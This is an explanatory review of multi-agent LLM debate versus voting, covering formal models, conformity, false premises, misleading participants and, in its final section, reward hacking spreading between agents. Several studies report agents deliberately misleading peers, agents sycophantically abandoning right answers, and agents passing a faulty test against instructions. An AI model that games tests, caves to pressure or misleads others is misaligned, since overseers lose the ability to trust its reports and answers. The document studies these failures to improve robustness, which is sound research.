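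The limited evidence on larger models is mixed. When Choi and colleagues repeated their test with a 32B model, voting still accounted for most of the gain. The audit also covers a study of tool-using agents, in which collaboration stopped helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. However, the largest model that Ferreira and colleagues tested, Llama 4 Scout, scored 87% on MMLU when its agents debated with contrasting personas, compared with 83% for a vote. On CommonsenseQA the scores were 91% and 89%. Personas made debates less accurate for most of the smaller models, so more capable models may benefit from varied viewpoints that distract weaker ones. But each benchmark had only 100 questions, so debate led by four questions on MMLU and two on CommonsenseQA.

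## When does arguing correct an error, and when does it spread one?

Even when a debate is no more accurate than a vote, it has usually changed many answers. In the test of selective debate, for example, Llama's debates corrected 47 of the vote's wrong answers and spoiled 37 right ones. Researchers have built several mathematical models of what determines whether debate corrects more answers than it spoils. The models differ mainly in whether an agent counts a peer's answer as one more vote or judges the reasoning behind it.

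### Agents that only count answers

Choi and colleagues explain the tie with a model in which each agent keeps a tally of support for every possible answer. The agent's chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the tally. In each round the agent sees its peers' answers and adds one to the tally for each of them. If $\alpha_t$ is the list of tallies after round $t$ and $c_t$ counts the answers the agent has just seen, then

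$$\alpha_t=\alpha_{t-1}+c_t$$

Let $p_t$ be the right answer's share of the tally, which is the agent's belief in it. Choi and colleagues prove that if the peers' average belief in the right answer equals the agent's own, then

$$\mathbb{E}[p_t \mid \alpha_{t-1}]=p_{t-1}$$

so the expected belief is the same after a round as before it. Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale. A gambler's money in a fair game behaves the same way, since each bet may win or lose but the expected change is zero.

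Suppose an agent's tally is 3 for the right answer and 1 for a wrong one, a belief of 0.75, and it hears from three peers who are each right with probability 0.75. On average they add 2.25 to the right answer's tally and 0.75 to the wrong one's. The expected belief is then $(3+2.25)/(4+3)=0.75$, as before. The belief still moves in any particular round:

| Peers who give the right answer | Chance | Agent's belief afterwards |
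|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42.2% | 0.857 |
| 2 | 42.2% | 0.714 |
| 1 | 14.1% | 0.571 |
| 0 | 1.6% | 0.429 |

The result depends on the assumption that agents count answers rather than weigh arguments. A peer with a careful proof and a peer with an arithmetic slip each add one to the tally. The condition about equal beliefs matters less. An agent that starts less informed than its peers will tend to improve, but it will also make its peers worse, and Choi and colleagues show that a measure of the whole group's belief is still not expected to rise or fall.

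The same model explains why voting works so well. If each agent has a 40% chance of giving the right answer and a 30% chance of giving each of two wrong ones, adding enough agents makes the right answer almost certain to win the vote. But if a wrong answer is the most likely one, adding enough agents makes that answer almost certain to win.

Debate can make the vote worse even if it leaves each agent's expected accuracy unchanged, because a vote works best when agents make their mistakes independently. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi models agents that sometimes copy a random peer. Their expected accuracy stays the same, but their answers grow more alike until they all agree, and the chance that they agree on the right answer equals the accuracy of one agent. If five agents are each right 75% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time when they answer independently, but only 75% of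 the time once copying has made them all agree. After debating, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B were unanimously wrong on 16.4% of the MMLU-Pro questions they debated, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples.

Choi and colleagues found that their agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. This is weak evidence of neutral copying, because agents who persuade one another could also produce a flat average if good and bad arguments won equally often. One result looks worse than neutral copying would produce. The Qwen agents' vote on arithmetic was already less accurate than a single run after two rounds of exchange, and it fell further to 67.0% after three.

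### Headroom, recovery and damage

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, treat the theorem as a boundary case and ask what a debate must do to beat a vote on the agents' first answers. They sort questions into three groups. On some, the vote is already right. On others the vote is wrong but at least one agent is right, and the share of questions in this group is the recoverable headroom, $H$. On the rest, no agent is right. The gain from debating is then

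$$G=H\,R+N\,I-V\,L$$

Here $R$ is the recovery rate, the share of the headroom that the debate turns into right final answers. $N$ is the share of questions on which no agent was right at first, and $I$ is the share of those that the debate still gets right. $V$ is the vote's accuracy, and $L$ is the damage rate, the share of the vote's right answers that the debate makes wrong. The formula follows from these definitions, so it holds for any debate, whether its agents count votes or weigh arguments.

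To take invented values, suppose the vote is right on 70% of questions, some agent is right on another 12%, and nobody is right on the remaining 18%. The debate recovers 40% of the headroom, finds the right answer to 5% of the questions nobody had solved, and spoils 3% of the right votes:

$$0.12\times0.40+0.18\times0.05-0.70\times0.03=+0.036$$

The debate beats the vote by 3.6 points. If the damage rate rises from 3% to 9%, the gain becomes $0.048+0.009-0.063=-0.006$, and the debate loses to the vote even though it recovers as many answers as before. The damage rate has a large effect because it applies to so many right answers. In this example, one extra point on the damage rate cancels nearly six extra points on the recovery rate.

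Zhao and colleagues measured these quantities with two small models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo3-7B. Each team had four agents that answered independently and then exchanged answers five times, and a judge model broke any tie in the final vote. The agents were not identical copies. Zhao and colleagues made hundreds of variants of each model by adding a little random noise to its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and looked for four that would cover one another's mistakes. They selected some teams with the help of an answer key and others using only the pattern of agreement among the variants. They chose the teams on competition maths and then tested them on 300 questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU:

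| Team | First vote | Headroom | Recovery rate | Recovered | Newly right | Spoiled | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, chosen by agreement | 72.3% | 11.7% | 45.7% | +5.3 | +0.7 | −2.0 | +4.0 |
| Qwen, chosen with answer key | 75.3% | 8.3% | 48.0% | +4.0 | +0.3 | −3.0 | +1.3 |
| OLMo, chosen by agreement | 55.3% | 14.7% | 36.4% | +5.3 | +0.7 | −3.0 | +3.0 |
| OLMo, chosen with answer key | 54.0% | 15.3% | 26.1% | +4.0 | +0.3 | −2.0 | +2.3 |

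The last four columns are in percentage points of all questions, so the gains are 4 to 12 questions out of 300. Nearly all the improvement came from right answers that some agent already had at the start, and the debates recovered less than half of the headroom.

Debate can fail to correct an error even when someone in the group has the right answer. On MATH500, a set of harder maths problems, the four OLMo teams had between 3.3 and 6.3 points of headroom, yet all of them scored 0.3 to 1.7 points lower after debating than in their first vote.

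Headroom also fell quickly in the Qwen teams, from an average of 7.9 points across five benchmarks before the first exchange to 1.1 points after the fifth. This was partly because the vote's accuracy rose by 2.1 points, but mostly because the share of questions on which at least one agent was right fell by 4.7 points. Most of the improvement in the vote's accuracy came in the first two exchanges. To check that the tie-breaking judge wasn't responsible for this improvement, Zhao and colleagues also applied the judge to the first answers, which gave 76.5%, compared with 78.5% after three exchanges.

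Zhao and colleagues also compared ordinary debate, among unmodified copies, with a vote over 20 samples. Debate averaged 74.8% against the vote's 71.6% with Qwen, and 60.1% against 58.2% with OLMo. Most of debate's lead with Qwen comes from a set of 60 moral questions, on which debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. Without that set, the lead shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8. When Zhao and colleagues later ran the debate five more times, it averaged 67.7% on the moral questions, so scores from a single run on such a small set are not very reliable.

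### Evidence that agents weigh arguments

If agents only counted their peers' answers, they could recover from an error only by luck. To test whether agents do more than count, Zhao and colleagues held a question and an agent's first answer fixed and changed only its peers' messages. For each of the two models, they used 50 saved debates from each of two benchmarks, GPQA and MMLU-Redux, choosing only debates that contained both right and wrong first answers.

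The most telling test compared a correct and an incorrect rationale that were matched in length and contained no mention of an answer, so an agent that only counted answers could not tell them apart. Yet in all four combinations of model and benchmark, the agent favoured the right answer more after the correct rationale than after the incorrect one. The average difference in log odds was between 2.0 and 5.5, and a difference of 2 makes the odds of the right answer about seven times as high.

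Zhao and colleagues compared how agents were affected by up to three short messages backing the right answer and by one full response from a peer who had answered correctly. The full response had about as much effect as two short messages on GPQA, and more than three on MMLU-Redux.

These values bear on whether a right minority can win. Zhao and colleagues extend the counting model by letting an agent add extra weight $W$ to an answer for the evidence behind it. An agent comes to prefer the right answer over a more popular wrong one only if

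$$W_{\text{right}}-W_{\text{wrong}}>\text{the wrong answer's lead}$$

where the lead includes any advantage the wrong answer had in the agent's own initial belief. If three agents back a wrong answer and one backs the right one, a response worth two votes won't be enough, but a response worth more than three might be. The three wrong agents will have written rationales too, so the right one has to be clearly better.

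Three short messages in favour of the right answer also raised the agents' accuracy, from 32.5% to 65.5% on average. This shows that peers can easily sway an agent, but an agent that only counted how many peers backed each answer would have changed its answer too.

Some models may be better than others at weighing arguments. In the same study, debate barely improved on the first vote for the older Qwen2.5-3B, as the martingale theorem would predict, while Qwen3-4B improved and kept its gain. But the two curves average over different benchmarks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model.

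### Why stronger agents can lose

A debate can also make a group worse when its agents correct errors more readily than they make them. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi supposes that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability $a$ and a right agent becomes wrong with probability $b$. If a share $p$ of agents are right, the expected change is

$$(1-p)\,a-p\,b$$

which is zero when $p$ equals the threshold

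$$p^*=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

If agents correct wrong answers at a rate of 0.20 and abandon right ones at a rate of 0.05, the threshold is $0.20/0.25=0.8$. A group that starts at 60% accuracy rises to 65% after one round, and a group that starts at 90% falls to 87.5%. Further rounds bring both closer to 80%. The stronger group gets worse, even though its agents are four times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one, because it starts with nine right answers for every wrong one.

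Strong models may still gain from discussion, because a stronger model probably also gives up right answers less often. If the rate of spoiling fell from 0.05 to 0.01, the threshold would rise to 95%, and the 90% group would gain. The calculation also treats an agent's chance of switching as constant, though it probably depends on how many peers disagree.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, measured both rates in teams of ten copies of a small model. Each agent read the answers of all nine peers and revised its own twice. In a comparison condition, ten agents revised their answers twice without seeing anybody else's. The tests were GSM-Hard, which has school word problems with awkwardly large numbers, and a selection of difficult MMLU subjects. The threshold in this table comes from putting their rates into the formula:

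| Model and test | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Threshold | One agent, one answer | Debate | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 18.8% | 6.9% | 73% | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM-Hard | 8.0% | 10.9% | 42% | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B, GSM-Hard | 10.7% | 70.0% | 13% | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 18.9% | 12.9% | 59% | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
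| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 15.8% | 21.4% | 42% | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B, MMLU | 17.7% | 14.8% | 54% | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% |

In all six cases, as predicted, debate beat a single answer where the single agent's accuracy was below the threshold and did worse where it was above. This is only a loose check, because the switching rates and the accuracy figures partly describe the same changes, and because the debate column scores a vote by ten agents, which improves accuracy even without debate.

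The last column is stronger evidence against debate. Agents that revised alone and then voted scored higher than the debaters in every row, although the differences for Llama were not statistically significant. Reading one another's answers therefore doesn't seem to explain why the debaters did better than a single agent.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a related warning about switching rates. If an agent ignores its peers and answers every question afresh each round, with an 80% chance of being right, its wrong answers become right 80% of the time and its right answers become wrong 20% of the time. The threshold is then 80%, even though no agent has persuaded another. To measure persuasion, a researcher needs, for comparison, agents that answer again without reading their peers' answers.

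The most extreme result is Ministral's on GSM-Hard, where agents abandoned 70% of their right answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna think the longer prompt itself disrupted the model. They also had agents read rationales about unrelated problems, and Ministral scored 31.3%. So about 17 points of the 28-point gap between debate and revising alone could come from the extra text, and the other 11 from what the peers wrote about the problem.

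### What agents with the same evidence can learn

Messages between agents that have all read the same prompt can't add information about the answer, as the comparison of debate with voting has already shown. The proof takes one step. Each agent computes its messages from what it has read and some random choices, and no computation can put into a message information about the answer that was missing from its inputs. Where agents also have private evidence, the same step limits what a debate can teach. If $Y$ is the answer, $X$ the shared evidence, $X_1,\dots,X_K$ the private evidence and $H$ the transcript, then

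$$I(Y;H\mid X)\le I(Y;X_1,\dots,X_K\mid X)$$

A designer has to judge the agents' private evidence as a whole. Suppose three agents each see a different coin toss and must say whether the number of heads is odd. One agent alone can only guess, and so can any two who compare notes, but all three together can work out the answer. A designer who checked the evidence only one or two pieces at a time would wrongly conclude that the agents had nothing useful to tell one another.

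These limits hold for an ideal reader, but real models can fail to infer things that their prompt implies. In the rolling-circle puzzle, the objection about the extra turn added no information in this formal sense, yet it corrected the answer by giving the judge a reasoning step that the first agent had missed.

In the debates Zhao and colleagues measured, agents spread right answers that one of them had found but rarely produced new ones. This suggests that debate is most likely to help with problems whose solution is hard to find but easy to recognise, though nobody in these studies sorted questions that way.

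### Conformity among honest agents

An agent conforms when it changes its answer because others hold a different one, and not because they have a better argument. None of the agents in these experiments was trying to mislead the others. How far conformity spreads errors depends on how strongly agents respond to numbers, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compares three possibilities:

| An agent's chance of switching | What happens to the group |
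|---|---|
| Is the same however many peers disagree | Accuracy moves towards the threshold $p^*$ |
| Grows in proportion to the share who disagree | No expected change, if right and wrong peers are equally persuasive |
| Grows faster than the share who disagree | The majority gets bigger, whether it is right or wrong |

In the last case, a wrong agent switches with probability $a p^2$ and a right one with probability $b(1-p)^2$, so the expected change in the share who are right is

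$$p(1-p)\,[\,a p-b(1-p)\,]$$

With $a$ and $b$ both 0.4, a round of debate raises the share of agents who are right from 60% to about 62%, or lowers it from 40% to about 38%. Debate then corrects errors on questions that most agents get right and spreads them on questions that most get wrong. The agents end up agreeing in both cases, so agreement after a debate is weaker evidence that an answer is right than agreement before it.

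Bertalanič and Fortuna found that agents adopted the most common answer from the previous round between 58% and 86% of the time in five of six combinations of model and test. In the sixth, Ministral on GSM-Hard, the rate was 26.5%. On GSM-Hard, Qwen agents adopted the common answer almost as often when they saw two peers (69.4%) as when they saw all nine (73.4%). Adding randomness to make the models' first answers more varied didn't reliably reduce conformity. Qwen's rate fell from 85.5% to 80.9% on the MMLU questions but rose by 3.4 points on GSM-Hard.

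A high rate does not prove conformity, because the common answer is often right and an agent may have checked the reasoning behind it. In this experiment, however, the agents had little reasoning to check, because Bertalanič and Fortuna cut each peer's rationale to 140 tokens to save space. They also listed the peers in order of stated confidence. Agents that can read one another's full arguments may conform less.

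In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's puzzles with divided evidence, most agents started out wrong. When an agent and its four peers all named the wrong candidate, the agent changed its mind 4.4% of the time, compared with 63.0% when it read messages about other puzzles instead. The same four names appeared in every puzzle, so the unrelated messages may have pushed agents towards other candidates at random. Even so, seeing four peers make the same mistake seems to have kept the agent from reconsidering it.

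When agents conform, they can outvote an agent that has the right answer. On 14 to 24% of MMLU questions, the teams that Bertalanič and Fortuna studied voted for a wrong answer although at least one agent still had the right one after the last round. MMLU questions have four options, so with ten agents some of these right answers are probably lucky guesses. Luck is a less likely explanation on GSM-Hard, where answers are large numbers. The figure there was 6% for Qwen, 9% for Llama and 32% for Ministral.

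According to Bertalanič and Fortuna, Wynn and colleagues (2025) showed that debate can lower accuracy over time, even when stronger models outnumber weaker ones, because agents give up correct answers under pressure from other agents. Bertalanič and Fortuna also cite work that formally defines sycophancy between agents and finds that it leads to premature consensus and lower accuracy than a single agent achieves.

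Agents don't always give in. Qian's agents rarely changed their answers, though they were debating opinion questions, which have no right answer for a peer to point out.

### Assembling agents that make different mistakes

The formula for the gain suggests three ways to improve a debate: increasing the headroom, raising the recovery rate and reducing the damage. Increasing the headroom requires agents that fail on different questions.

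Mixing models is the obvious way to make agents' mistakes differ, but it doesn't guarantee a better result. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between the agents' successes fell by 0.175, but the vote improved by only 0.3 points. In the larger study by Ferreira and colleagues, mixed teams did slightly worse when they debated than when they only voted.

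Over five repeated runs on all the benchmarks, debates among Zhao and colleagues' selected teams of variants scored between 1.0 and 2.0 points higher than debates among unmodified copies. On 300 new maths questions, a team of the four most accurate Qwen variants produced at least one right answer to 278. A team whose members were selected to cover one another's mistakes did so for 283, and a team selected by agreement alone did so for 281, although one of its members ranked only 181st out of 500 for accuracy.

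A designer can also choose agents that reason differently. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues recorded each variant's internal state after the first 64 tokens of its reasoning, grouped similar states together, and selected four agents that tended to start differently. This method needs neither an answer key nor a comparison of final answers. The four agents scored 77.0% on MMLU-Redux as a team, compared with 75.4% for the four most accurate variants.

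Giving the agents different roles is easier, but the results vary by subject. Choi and colleagues had a mathematician, a lawyer, an economist, a programmer and a general assistant debate grade-school word problems. The agents scored 80.3% after two rounds of debate, while a vote on their first answers scored 93.7%. The lawyer and economist may have had little to add to these problems. On medical questions, a team that included a doctor and a psychologist scored 84.2% by debating and 82.4% by voting.

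### Protecting right answers during the debate

Headroom shrinks once agents start reading one another's work, so it makes sense to have them write their first answers independently and to keep those answers. Voting on them is also an alternative to continuing the debate. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test on MMLU-Pro, this would have saved 78% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, well within the margin of error. Zhao and colleagues' judge read the candidate answers only to break a tie, so their experiments don't show whether a judge that could overrule the majority would recover more of the right answers that debate loses.

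Filtering keeps minority answers in view during the debate. *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds a filter model that reads all the replies after each round and picks the ones that disagree most with one another and with the majority. Suppose two agents answer A and one answers B. The agents that answered A then read only the case for B, so they don't see their own answer repeated, while the agent that answered B still reads everything. The filter returns only the numbers of the replies to keep, and the software passes those replies on word for word. This matters with small models. When the filter had to write out the replies itself, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on arithmetic fell from 74.7% to 57.0%.

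The prompts also tell each agent the result of the last vote and how uncertain each peer's model was about its answer. With four agents, the average scores over six benchmarks were:

| Model | Plain debate | Vote on first answers | Filtered debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 52.9% | 49.9% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.3% | 61.4% | 64.0% |
| Falcon3-7B | 72.2% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.9% | 68.5% | 71.1% |

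Filtered debate beat both alternatives with every model, but the vote used much less computation. Nguyen and colleagues also report the better of two rounds for each debate, which gives debate two chances at a high score.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from preserving disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues tried filters that kept the most similar or most certain replies. On arithmetic with Qwen2.5-3B, plain debate scored 46.3%, the similarity filter 73.0%, the certainty filter 75.3% and the disagreement filter 79.7%. Each of the first two filters produced most of the disagreement filter's gain over plain debate. Keeping the dissenting replies added a few more points, though scores varied by several points between runs.

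Choi and colleagues try to limit the damage debate does. In one design, an agent whose answer matched the majority in the last round keeps it. In another, each agent adopts the majority's answer with a probability of 30% and otherwise answers again. After three rounds, these rules raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 71.1% to 76.2% and 76.3%. Most of the gain came from arithmetic, where plain debate had done the most harm. Both rules still fell slightly short of the 76.9% achieved by voting without debate, which is not surprising because they protect the majority's answer but don't help a minority that is right.

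To see how much better a debate could be, they also let agents keep any correct answer, which requires knowing the answer key. The average rose to over 82%. The agents had therefore produced enough correct answers to beat the vote comfortably, but could not tell which ones to keep.

Asking agents to check more carefully didn't solve this problem. Zhao and colleagues compared a prompt that told Qwen agents to verify their answer against their peers' with one that told them to compare solutions and revise if needed. After five exchanges, at least one agent had the right answer on 79.3% of questions with the first prompt and 81.6% with the second. The second prompt preserved more right answers, but the agents didn't adopt them, and final accuracy was nearly the same, at 78.2% with the first prompt and 78.1% with the second.

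An outside checker can prevent errors that the agents cannot, by approving or blocking each change of answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates how accurate the checker must be. The group that was 90% right lost accuracy by debating, with switching rates of 0.20 from wrong to right and 0.05 from right to wrong. If a checker approved every good change, that group would gain accuracy as long as fewer than 44% of the bad changes got through. A program can do this checking for arithmetic or computer code. A fair comparison would then use the same program with voting too, since it could also pick out right answers among independent samples.

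## Which style holds up better against misleading prompts and participants?

In most of the experiments so far, the questions were neutral and every agent tried to find the right answer. But a user may build a mistake into a question or insist that a right answer is wrong, and an agent in a debate may mislead the others. Neither style is safer against all of these threats. A single chain of thought involves no other agents, so none can mislead it or catch a false premise. A debate can recover from some errors, though a vote among independent answers often resists a misleading minority just as well.

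### False premises and stated opinions

Written reasoning gives most models some protection against an opinion in the prompt. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* tested six models on about 3,100 questions with known answers. The prompt suggested a wrong answer, either as the user's own guess or as the view of a Stanford professor. This table covers the questions that each model had answered correctly without any suggestion, and shows how often it switched to the wrong answer:

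| Model | User's guess, no reasoning | User's guess, with reasoning | Professor's view, no reasoning | Professor's view, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |

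Five of the six models gave in less often when they reasoned, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave in more often. All six date from early 2025 or before, so current models may behave differently. The models gave in more often on questions with no right answer, such as moral dilemmas, which are closer to the town centre question.

In a debate, every agent reads the same prompt and so meets the same false premise. Suppose each agent has a probability $d$ of noticing it. If $n$ agents notice independently, the chance that at least one does is

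$$1-(1-d)^n$$

If each agent has a $d=0.2$ chance of noticing the false premise, there is a 49% chance that at least one of three agents notices it, compared with 20% for a single agent. That overstates the benefit, because copies of one model tend to miss the same things, and an agent that notices still has to persuade the others. If the model can't know that the premise is false, as with the invented council survey about driving, $d$ is close to zero and adding agents doesn't help.

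An assigned opponent looks for weaknesses, so it may question a premise that a peer would accept. But it has a reason to do so only if the premise helps the other side. Suppose a user says science has proved that the flavour enhancer MSG is harmful, and asks whether to stop cooking with it. An agent defending MSG would gain by disputing that claim. If the user instead asks which of MSG's proven health risks is worst, one agent can argue for cancer and the other for migraines, and neither gains by pointing out that scientists generally consider MSG safe.

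The MSG example comes from Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, who tested leading questions on three small models. They compared a single answer with a peer-revision debate among four copies of the model. Each question had a neutral wording and two slanted ones, and this table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly under all three:

| Model | TruthfulQA, alone | TruthfulQA, debate | MMLU, alone | MMLU, debate | BoolQ, alone | BoolQ, debate |
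|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 20.8 | 0.2 | 34.0 | 29.2 | 36.1 | 39.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 29.9 | 12.1 | 43.2 | 38.6 | 56.2 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.4 | 2.0 | 59.0 | 42.3 | 62.8 | 52.5 |

Debate helped in only two of the nine comparisons, both on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. It also lowered accuracy by 9 to 14 points on neutrally worded MMLU questions, so slanted wording doesn't explain all of the harm. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the slant seemed to matter more in a debate. Changing from neutral to negatively slanted wording lowered Mistral's accuracy by 12 points when it answered alone and by 23 points when it debated. However, most of the debate scores on TruthfulQA are multiples of 1/99, which suggests that the debates covered about 99 of its 817 questions. Phi-3 Mini's score of 0.2% is not a multiple of 1/99, so it doesn't fit even that sample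 size.

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) found that larger models recovered better from a short false passage added to the prompt as background information. When the passage was relevant to the question, it lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 points, depending on the model and task. Irrelevant passages usually lowered it by 6 points at most.

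Becker and colleagues then gave the same false passage to all three agents in a debate, and compared the result with a vote over three independent samples given the same passage. Debate beat the vote by up to 24 points. It did better on all three tasks (common sense, factual questions and moral judgement) with GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS 120B, and on two of them with Llama 3.3 70B. But the debates were still 16 to 45 points less accurate than a single agent that wasn't given the passage, and they used about ten times as many tokens as the vote.

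A simpler defence was to add one sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points in debates that ended in a vote. It did not measurably reduce accuracy when the passage was true. Becker and colleagues also tried a verifier agent that listed unsupported claims before the vote, but it never raised accuracy. They think the list came too late, after the agents had stated their solutions.

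Agreement at the end of a debate doesn't show that the premise was sound. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) reports that debate improved on the first vote by about one percentage point with two of three models, but made agents unanimously wrong more often with all three.

### Pushback after a right answer

A user can also challenge an answer without giving a reason to doubt it. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) measured how often such challenges changed the answers of three small models on a screened set of MMLU questions. The rate varied widely, from 0.8% for Gemma 2 9B to 10.7% for Mistral 7B and 38.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. According to *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, written reasoning also makes models less likely to give in to this kind of challenge.

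In a debate, peers who disagree with an agent that has the right answer also give it reasons to change that answer. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* that agents often give up right answers instead of challenging flawed reasoning.

In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) examined debates that began with the agents disagreeing and at least one of them right. They counted a debate as a failure unless every agent ended with the right answer or, if there was a judge, the judge chose it. On CommonsenseQA, debates between two copies of Qwen3-32B failed 82% of the time without a judge and 41% with one. The 82% includes debates that ended in disagreement, so it overstates how often agents gave up right answers. The 41% is only a little better than the 50% expected from picking one of the two agents' answers at random. With three copies,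 the failure rates were 43% without a judge and 50% with one.

Yao and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini rate how much each agent echoed the others. Agents that more often gave up right answers received higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.90. But the two measures overlap, because the researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to treat changing an answer to match others, without independent reasoning, as a sign of echoing.

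These experiments show that both a single model and a debate can abandon correct answers. They don't show which abandons more, because none of them tested both with the same pushback.

### A wrong or misleading participant

A lone model can be misled by others only if their text enters its prompt. In a debate, every agent reads what the others write, so even an honest agent can mislead them if it is wrong and seldom revises its answer. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* describes debates among three models that diagnose plant diseases from photographs. Grok-4.20 revised its verdict in only 1.3% of cases and was among the least accurate, yet Qwen-VL cited Grok's reasoning 324 times as its reason for changing a verdict.

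Becker and colleagues tested an honest but misinformed agent more directly by giving the false passage to only one of the three agents. In this setup, debate was never significantly more accurate than a vote with the same mix of agents, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 points less accurate. Debate gives the misinformed agent a chance to persuade the other two, which could otherwise outvote it. When two agents had read the passage, debate was usually more accurate than a vote, because the misinformed agents would already have enough votes to win without a debate.

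The misinformed agent had more influence because it disagreed more often. In any one disagreement, an uninformed agent was no more likely to adopt the misinformed agent's answer than any other dissenting peer's. The misinformed agent also had more influence when it spoke last, so Becker and colleagues advise designers to control the speaking order.

A participant that tries to mislead the others can do much more damage. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten agents discuss a factual question for 16 rounds. They repeated this with six models and three sets of questions, and privately asked each honest agent for its answer after every round. When all ten agents were honest, 0.6% finished with a particular false answer. That share rose to 44.8% of the honest agents when one agent argued for the false answer, and to 60.5% when three did.

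Having more honest agents gave little protection. In a separate comparison on the same questions, 45.6% of honest agents adopted the false answer when paired with one misleading agent, compared with 39.3% in the group of ten. The difference was not statistically significant.

Honest agents were also misled more often than the discussion showed. With three misleading agents, honest agents gave the false answer in private after 51.6% of their turns but openly endorsed it in only 19.7%. Agents that still gave the right answer in private publicly rejected the false one in only 61.9% of their turns. Knowing the answer beforehand did not reliably protect agents either. On one set of questions, HY3 and GPT-OSS 120B both knew 85% of the facts before the discussion, but with three misleading agents present, HY3 abandoned 25% of those facts and GPT-OSS 80%.

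Huang and colleagues studied open discussion. They didn't warn the honest agents, ask them to check claims, or assign anyone to oppose the false answer, so a structured debate might do better.

Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, found a kind of debate that improved resistance to misleading peers. They held peer-revision debates on hard maths problems among three copies of Llama 3.1 70B, then replaced one copy with GPT-OSS 120B. The honest agents' final accuracy was 42% in the original group, 71% when the new agent was honest and 22% when it tried to mislead them.

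The 71% appears to include the new agent's own answers. Even if that agent had solved every problem, the two Llama agents would have had to average over 56%, which is still much better than before. GPT-OSS is probably stronger at maths than Llama, so the improvement may come from its ability rather than from its being a different model.

A designer may not know whether a new participant is trustworthy. If an honest participant raises accuracy by $B$ and a misleading one lowers it by $L$, adding one helps on average as long as the chance that it is misleading is below

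$$q^*=\frac{B}{B+L}$$

Here $B$ is 29 points and $L$ is 20, so $q^*$ is about 59%. Nilayam and colleagues apply the same formula to the share of changed answers that ended up wrong. That share was 89% in the original group, 35% with the honest newcomer and 90% with the misleading one, so their threshold is about 98%. A misleading agent looks almost harmless on this measure because nearly all the changed answers in the original group ended up wrong even without it.

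They also tested a group that already contained a misleading agent. Among the problems that every honest agent had first solved, they counted how often at least one of those agents later gave a wrong answer. The rate was 13.6% in a group of three honest Llamas and 30.8% when one Llama was misleading. It fell to 6.1% when GPT-OSS replaced one of the two remaining honest Llamas, partly because GPT-OSS was then counted among the honest agents. With GPT-4.1 agents, the same replacement lowered the rate from 9.1% to 5.4%.

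Working through the problem before accepting advice may help as well. In *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*, Wiesmeier, Busch and colleagues (2026) gave a lead agent one misleading adviser on a question about pressure in a pipe. GPT-4o mini accepted the wrong answer in every trial when its prompt contained no warning. With a warning, it rejected the wrong answer in 47% of trials, and in up to 87% when it also wrote at length instead of concisely. Wiesmeier and colleagues suspect writing at length made it more likely to solve the problem itself first. If so, writing a chain of thought before reading anyone else's answer would also protect an agent in a debate.

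### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up bad practices from one another without any argument. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six frontier models. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Agents wrote code that had to pass several tests, but one test was faulty and correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

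When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' code. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The effect varied by model. One accepted cheat raised GPT-5.6 Terra's cheating rate from 17% to 58%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

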